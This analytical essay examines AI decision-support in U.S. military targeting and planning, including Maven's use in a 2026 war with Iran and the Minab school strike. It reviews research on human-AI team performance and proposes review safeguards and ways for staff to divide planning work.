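On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. American forces used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before. Palantir supplies the software, which puts satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with a box. A user can select a target, compare the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft or weapon that could reach it, and order the strike. A recommendation algorithm can also rank the options.

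Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described this as going from identifying a target to "coming up with a course of action". In the public demonstrations that CSIS describes, "course of action" means the choice of what to hit a target with, which is narrower than its meaning in planning doctrine. That task is similar to the one in the Air Force's second DASH experiment.

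A pace of 1,000 targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't by itself show whether the review was adequate, because many people can work at once and they can prepare fixed targets in advance. At ten minutes of review per target, 20 people could get through 1,000 in a little over eight hours. At an hour per target, it would take about 42 people working around the clock. To judge the review, one would also need to know how many people did it and what they had to check.

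CSIS's best evidence of productivity comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which roughly 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. This evidence has a similar gap, because CSIS doesn't report what share of targets either cell got wrong.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said in March that AI tools were cutting work that took hours or days to seconds, and that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop noted that he did not name the tools. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

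The number of targets is also a poor measure of whether the campaign was working. American and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 by the end of the first month, according to O'Connor, and in July Cooper reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. Yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the Strait of Hormuz was still effectively blockaded. Steven Feldstein, a former U.S. official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory, and that the targeting systems do not address whether more strikes bring strategic success. For a planner, this failure is the more important one, because even if Maven worked well, somebody still had to work out how hitting those targets would end the war.

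### The school in Minab

On the first day, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A U.N. fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other death counts range from 156 to at least 175.

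The school had its own website by 2026 and stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International found from satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, that the school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

One explanation is human error in intelligence work. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said the site was probably on a list the military had built over decades and that analysts had missed the changes around it. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since an internet search could have revealed the school. That seems too confident, because software searches the internet only if somebody has set it up to.

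The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that supports the human explanation. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Officials later reviewed the building several times without updating its database entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late.

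AI has a larger role in other accounts. EconoTimes reports that Bloomberg's sources said Maven took in the outdated record and included the site among its recommendations for the first day. They also said that some staff at the regional command trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about their team's role. But Bloomberg did not report that software ordered or carried out the attack.

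According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform displayed repeated warnings that the intelligence was old and needed checking, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If both sets of sources are right, staff relied too much on a machine's recommendation while disregarding machine warnings about the same target.

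These explanations are compatible. People left a wrong label in a database, software passed it on, and other people approved the strike without catching it. It is unclear whether AI made the mistake more likely. Several reviews had missed the wrong label, so a slower process might have missed it too. But Bloomberg reported that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, which may have removed a chance to notice the error. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI can speed up this type of error.

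The U.S. military has also made deadly targeting mistakes in which AI had no reported role. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. To judge whether Maven has made such mistakes more common, one would need to know what share of targets were wrong before and after its introduction, and nobody has published those figures.

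The role of Anthropic's Claude, which worked within Maven at the time, is even less clear. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets and instead works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

Pentagon investigators found that outdated intelligence, old satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting contributed to the Minab strike, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). But the Pentagon has not published those findings, so the public knows them only through press reports. Lawmakers demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November 3 elections.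 The findings were still unreleased on November 26, according to O'Connor. Until the Pentagon publishes them, this case is good evidence that human approval can fail to stop a bad strike, but not that AI caused the Minab strike.

### Planning tools in service

RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* points out that the attention to targeting can hide how armed forces use AI in planning. The clearest operational-level example is Thunderforge. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced that Scale AI would lead the project, starting with the U.S. commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. The intended uses included developing campaigns and allocating resources across a theatre, which are much closer to the relief commander's problem than ranking weapons for one target.

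The announcement described Thunderforge's purpose but gave no results. Scale AI's advertised figure covers only planning time. The company compares the advantage of such tools to making three chess moves for each one the opponent makes. That would be decisive in chess because every legal move takes effect at once, but a headquarters that issues three plans while its units are still carrying out the first may just confuse them.

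NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought its own version of Maven for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs its military operations. It completed the purchase six months after stating the requirement, and presented this as one of its fastest purchases. The announced uses include planning, intelligence and targeting. The U.S. military uses Maven in every regional command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

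CSIS reports that Palantir's documents list "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" among Maven's basic capabilities. A former Maven technology officer said that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. But CSIS gives no example of a campaign plan made this way, so it is hard to tell how much staffs use Maven for planning.

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network with its commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. Its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn their findings into options for commanders within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department says the agents do not select or strike targets by themselves. But they turn only some findings into options, which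 could create the triage trap that Talbert describes.

In *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commands new target options 'within seconds'*, an intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that it is a major challenge to track how every agent performs across the Department of War, where offices have begun building their own. The department promises rigorous testing of Agent Network, but its announcement includes no test results.

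No independent measure of plan quality seems to exist for Thunderforge, NATO's Maven or Agent Network. Secrecy explains part of this, since commands can't publish their war plans for outsiders to assess. But the Pentagon may also lack good internal measures. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the Pentagon's wider effort to connect its command systems, of which Maven is now a core component. According to CSIS, the auditors found that the Pentagon had not yet set concrete goals for that effort or tracked progress towards them, and that awareness of lessons from its experiments was limited.

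## Which ways of dividing the work make the pair better than either alone?

A person who reviews an AI's answers can make them worse overall. Suppose an AI is right 90 percent of the time, and a reviewer corrects half of its errors but overturns 10 percent of its right answers. Out of 100 answers, the reviewer fixes 5 of the 10 wrong ones and spoils 9 of the 90 right ones. The pair is therefore right 86 percent of the time, less often than the AI alone.

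In general, if the AI's error rate is *e*, the reviewer corrects a share *c* of the errors and overturns a share *o* of the right answers, the review helps only when

*c* × *e* > *o* × (1 − *e*)

The more accurate the AI is, the smaller the share of its right answers a reviewer can overturn before the pair does worse than the AI alone. If the reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors and the AI is right 60 percent of the time, the reviewer can overturn up to a third of its right answers. That limit falls to about 5.6 percent when the AI is right 90 percent of the time, and to about 1.5 percent when it is right 97 percent of the time, as the best tool in the Air Force's third DASH experiment was.

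The formula gives every mistake equal weight, but mistakes in war are rarely equally serious. In the first example, the review would still be worthwhile if correcting an error mattered more than 1.8 times as much as changing a right answer to a wrong one. A staff also loses very little by replacing one workable plan with another. But the formula fits the factual claims in a plan, such as sailing times and fuel, quite well.

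### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the pairs did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

The researchers compared human-AI pairs with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. Pairs scored 0.27 standard deviations lower at deciding, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, and 0.19 higher at creating, in which they produce something open-ended such as a text or an image. Standard deviations put different kinds of scores on one scale. The gain for creating came from only 34 results and could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

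Their explanation is that creative work often has parts that suit different partners. A person can supply the idea and leave the routine work of filling it in to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice. Only three of the experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average result was positive but very uncertain.

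The result also depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. When people were better, the pair beat both by 0.46 on average. When the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an AI that was right 73 percent of the time at two different tasks. People identified 81 percent of bird pictures correctly alone and 90 percent with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was below the AI's own score. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own answer.

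The formula above implies that the people looking at birds corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 pictures. The people reading reviews introduced more errors than they corrected. A logistics officer checking a fuel estimate is probably closer to the first group, and an artillery officer filling in for a logistics officer may be closer to the second.

### Newer studies

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found a loss again in a much larger and almost entirely new set of studies, which covered generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Earlier results had given some reason to expect the losses to disappear as AI improved. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when it counted only studies from 2022 and 2023.

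| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the experiments | Mostly older, non-generative systems | Generative AI only |
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
| Pair compared with people alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

The loss is not clearly larger than before, because the margins of error overlap. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed a comparison with the better of the two, and the loss shrank to 0.20 when the researchers left out unusual experiments. Comparing the pair with whichever partner did better is also slightly unfair, because a headquarters doesn't know beforehand which one that will be.

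The comparison with people alone is encouraging, and it matters more for armed forces that won't let software choose a plan. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.53 means the average pair does better than about 70 percent of people working alone. The comparison with the better of the two partners working alone shows that most pairs still fail to use some of what one partner knows.

The 2026 analysis gives more support to dividing the work. Pairs did better on both comparisons when people and AI handled different parts of a task. However, the researchers tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these patterns may be due to chance. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. I would not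 reorganise a headquarters on this result alone, but it agrees with the explanation the same researchers gave in 2024.

Some human-AI pairs outperform both partners. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants decided how much stock to order. All of them saw a mathematical formula's suggestion, and some also saw a language model's adjustment of it. Those who saw the adjustment scored about 10 percent higher than the better of two alternatives, people with only the formula and the model with the formula. The work was done in sequence, so the model could add to the formula's suggestion and the person could add to the model's. Stock control is easier than choosing a campaign plan, though, because its results can be measured.

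### Five ways to arrange the work

The times below are rough estimates for a staff with about a day to plan.

| Arrangement | How it could help | Evidence | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People plan first, then see the AI's options | Keeps the staff from copying the AI's mistakes | Indirect, from pilots and writers | Several hours |
| The AI criticises a human plan | Finds flaws while people keep control of the idea | Officers' experience, without a comparison group | Up to an hour |
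| The AI must show several distinct options and their trade-offs | Leaves the commander a real choice | Mixed | An hour or more to check them |
| Confidence scores stay hidden until a person commits | Keeps a number from swaying the first judgement | Indirect, and partly unfavourable | Seconds |
| A second person or a written reason before approval | Makes careless approval harder | Little direct evidence | A minute for a reason, longer for a second person |

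### Planning before seeing the AI's options

Suppose a staff correctly answers 80 percent of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the transports can reach the harbour by day nine. An AI gets 90 percent right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 100 questions, they will on average agree on 74 and both be wrong on 2 of those. The staff can then spend its time on the 26 disagreements. The AI is right in 18 of them, so the pair beats the AI alone if the staff settles more than 18 correctly, and would reach 98 percent if the staff settled all 26 correctly.

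If the staff sees the AI's answers first, it may copy some of the AI's mistakes. Suppose both now get the same 8 questions wrong, though each is as accurate as before. Even if the pair settled every disagreement correctly, it would reach only 92 percent. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals* (2026) bases a mathematical theory of such teams on the same two quantities: how closely the partners' errors are correlated, and how well they can tell when they are right.

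The experiment with airline pilots supports planning first, since the pilots who received an early suggestion were more inclined to rely on it. The metaphor writers who began with their own ideas also kept more variety. But no controlled experiment seems to have compared planning first with seeing suggestions first in a military staff. The West Point cadets all answered before they saw any advice, so their results can't show how much answering first helped.

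Planning first may also make people stubborn. Officers who have spent four hours on a plan could dismiss a better one because it isn't theirs. One remedy is to stop at a sketch, which takes less time and is easier to abandon. Chapa and Cantu would place their checkpoints at steps such as initial mission analysis, comparison of courses of action and risk assessment. They would also have team leaders write template prompts in advance, so that planners don't have to invent questions under pressure. No controlled test supports either idea.

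### Using the AI as a critic

When the AI reviews a human plan, a poor objection takes the staff only a minute to read and does no other harm unless it persuades them to spoil something sound. The formula for human review of AI plans applies here too. In DASH 3, only 48 percent of the plans that people wrote in a hurry were viable. If AI criticism led a crew to repair half of the others, the crew could spoil up to 54 percent of its viable plans before the spoiled plans outnumbered the repaired ones.

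Criticism isn't always the best job for the AI. If the crew repaired half of its bad plans without spoiling any good ones, it would reach 74 percent, still far below the best tool's 97 percent. If software really is that much better at a narrow task, it makes more sense for the software to write the plans and for people to check specific parts. Nobody has published comparable figures for campaign planning, which depends more on judgements about allies, risk and purpose. For campaigns, it seems better to have people draft the concept and the AI attack it, mainly because a staff can safely ignore bad criticism.

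The Fort Polk brigade's officers found such questions useful, but there was no comparison group. A staff can get more from a critic by asking for objections to a particular assumption. A question like "What happens if the minesweepers are a day late?" gives the staff something to calculate, while a general warning to "consider logistics risks" mostly gives them more to read.

### Requiring several distinct options

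Talbert wants doctrine to specify when software must show competing explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer. An equivalent rule for planning tools would require them to show courses of action that differ in substance, each with its main assumptions and trade-offs.

The evidence for this proposal is mixed. The group of airline pilots that explored the most also accepted the poor route most often, so showing alternatives may not be enough. Choosing from a list is also a decision task, the kind of task in which pairs' performance suffered most in the 2024 analysis. However, most of the experiments had a measurable best answer, whereas a commander choosing between speed and losses has to decide what counts as best.

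The software should list the options without its recommendation, at least at first. If it marks one of three courses as the best, a tired staff may barely consider the other two. The option at the top of a list also looks like a recommendation, so the software could easily shuffle the order for each reader.

### Hiding the confidence score

Talbert also proposes that software show its recommendation but hide its confidence score until an analyst has recorded a first judgement. An analyst who sees a score of 94 percent may stop looking for reasons to doubt the target.

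But hiding the number removes only part of the anchoring, because an analyst who sees one highlighted building still knows what the software recommends. To remove the rest, the software would also have to hide its recommendation until the analyst had made a judgement, as in the arrangement where people plan before they see the AI's options.

Hiding scores can also discard useful information. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested AIs that were all right 66 percent of the time but differed in how well their confidence distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones. The measure was the chance that an AI was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50 percent is useless and 100 percent is perfect. Each 10-point rise in this measure improved the pair's accuracy relative to the better partner alone by about 2 percentage points. It also raised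 the odds that the pair would do better than either partner alone by nearly half.

The 2024 meta-analysis, however, found that showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. Perhaps many of the AIs gave confidence scores that didn't match their accuracy. A sensible compromise is to let the officer decide first, then show the score and allow a change of mind. This only helps where someone can check the scores against results, which rules out whole campaign plans.

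### Adding a second person or a written reason

A second reviewer doesn't automatically help. In the opening example, the first reviewer lowered accuracy from the AI's 90 percent to 86 percent. If a second reviewer checks that result and, like the first, corrects half the errors but overturns 10 percent of the right answers, accuracy falls further, to 84.4 percent.

Accuracy is higher if two people review the AI's answers separately and overturn one only when both find it wrong. If their judgements are independent, they catch a quarter of the 10 errors and overturn only 1 percent of the 90 right answers, which raises accuracy from 90 to 91.6 percent. The same two people can lower accuracy under a different rule for combining their views. Where a wrong approval could kill civilians, an army would want the opposite rule, under which either person can stop the strike, and should accept that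 it will lose some sound recommendations.

Two people find it hard to judge independently when they look at the same screen. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, describes NASA experiments in which flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues. Even with another person in the cockpit to catch mistakes, these crews followed wrong cues more often than crews with paper checklists, and they talked less before deciding.

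Talbert wants one person to find a target and another to authorise the strike, as is already usual in American practice. Small units could use a short break or a second check instead. He would also require one sentence explaining why this target meets the criteria at this moment, and would pause the authorisation if nobody could give one. He acknowledges that both measures take people or time, and that the sentence could become a formality. A language model could also write the sentence, which would then show nothing about what the officer thought.

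He also suggests making it as easy to question a target on the screen as to approve it. If questioning takes five clicks and approving takes one, people will tend to approve. This change seems worthwhile even without a trial, because it adds almost no time. No published study has tested any of his safeguards in a headquarters.

### Training and practice with faulty outputs

The evidence that training helps is weaker than its popularity suggests, because the West Point comparison couldn't show that training made the difference. The 2026 meta-analysis found that pairs gained less from AI when the people were online workers paid by the task than when they were other participants. This could mean that skill and motivation help, or only that the two groups did different tasks.

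Most of the other remedies are proposals. Chapa and Cantu recommend scenario-based practice and coaching from a few planners who already know the tools. Hay wants units to rehearse with AI that is wrong, manipulated or switched off, as soldiers practise with a map and compass in case GPS fails. He would run these trials at the Army's combat training centres and deprive some units of sleep to see when they begin to accept bad output. He argues that civilian studies can't reproduce the fatigue and danger soldiers would face when using the tools.

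Practice with planted errors would also let instructors measure a staff's *c* and *o*. Suppose they hide 20 errors among 200 figures, and the staff corrects 12 of them but wrongly changes 9 of the 180 correct figures. The staff catches 60 percent of the errors (*c*) and overturns 5 percent of the right answers (*o*). If the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time, the staff's review would correct 6 answers in every 100 and spoil 4.5. If the AI is wrong 5 percent of the time, the review would correct 3 and spoil 4.75, so this staff should check fewer things or check them more carefully.

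Such a test would somewhat overstate how well the staff catch errors, because people look harder when they know that someone has planted errors, and real errors may be rarer and less obvious. Instructors should also plant omissions, such as a missing risk, since a test made up of wrong numbers trains people to look only for wrong numbers.

Planning without the tool keeps a staff able to work when the network fails and gives officers practice in forming their own judgement. It doesn't teach them when the software is likely to be wrong. They can learn that only by using it and finding out afterwards whether it was right, so a staff probably needs exercises both with and without the tool.

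### What the rules require of a reviewer

The best-known American rule is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023, according to a March primer by the Congressional Research Service (2026). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, ordered an update by September 3 and a review every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since.

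The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing against adaptive enemies and screens that trained operators can readily understand. These are mostly duties for the people who build, test and buy weapons. The directive doesn't specify how long a reviewer must take, what evidence to check or when to refuse.

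CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the version of the directive before 2023, pointed out that the directive did not require a "human in the loop" and that the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy. The 2023 version kept the looser wording about appropriate judgement. People often describe the directive as requiring a human in the loop, and the Pentagon itself said, in a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop.

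More important for planners, the directive covers only weapon systems. A tool that drafts courses of action would normally fall outside it, even if the chosen plan decides where thousands of people fight. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software linking sensors to strikes should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring some targeting tools under the rules, but probably not a tool for comparing landing plans.

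Politicians disagree about where policy should go. A week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) warned the Pentagon that a rushed revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement. In the same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the language on human judgement into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The department would have to log failures and near misses. Such records would help an inquiry find out what a filter had removed, but the listed requirements again don't specify what the person has to do.

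The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and dozens of other states have endorsed it. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, and says that people who use or approve military AI should have enough training to understand its limits and reduce automation bias. But it is not legally binding and doesn't set out a review procedure, so an officer who had attended a course could approve a plan in 20 seconds and still comply.

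### Planning the island relief

The best-supported division of work for the relief force is for people to form the first concepts and the software to calculate, add options and criticise. No trial has tested this whole combination, and the evidence for each part is modest. The combination fits within the staff's 24 hours.

| Hours | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Read the order; the commander states the priority and the losses that would be unacceptable | Lists tasks, limits and deadlines for officers to check |
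| 4–8 | Three small groups each sketch a concept separately | Calculates sailing times and fuel on request, but offers no options |
| 8–11 | Compare the sketches, then read the software's options | Proposes plans unlike the sketches, with assumptions and trade-offs |
| 11–17 | Wargame the strongest plans | Raises objections and recalculates |
| 17–18 | The commander chooses and writes a reason | Nothing |
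| 18–24 | Check the order, each specialist in their own field | Drafts the order |

Suppose the three groups produce courses A, B and C, and the software then suggests flying four days' food to the garrison's airfield on day five. None of the groups had thought of this, because all were planning a landing. Combined with course B, it would raise the garrison's margin from one day to five. The air officer checks whether the aircraft are available, and the intelligence officer checks the enemy's air defences. If either finds a specific fault, they drop the idea, but a general dislike of it isn't enough.

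During the wargame, the software presents a case in which the enemy shoots down the supply flight, which would return the margin to one day. The staff decides to keep two fast ships loaded so they can sail to the harbour on day six if the flight fails. This takes two ships from the reserve, and the commander has to decide whether that is acceptable.

The commander might write, "Course B with the supply flight, because we cannot replace the transports and the garrison can wait." Other officers can then argue with that reason before the force sails. If the commander had only two hours to decide, the staff would have to drop the separate groups and most of the wargame. It could still spend perhaps ten minutes writing one sketch before opening the software's options.
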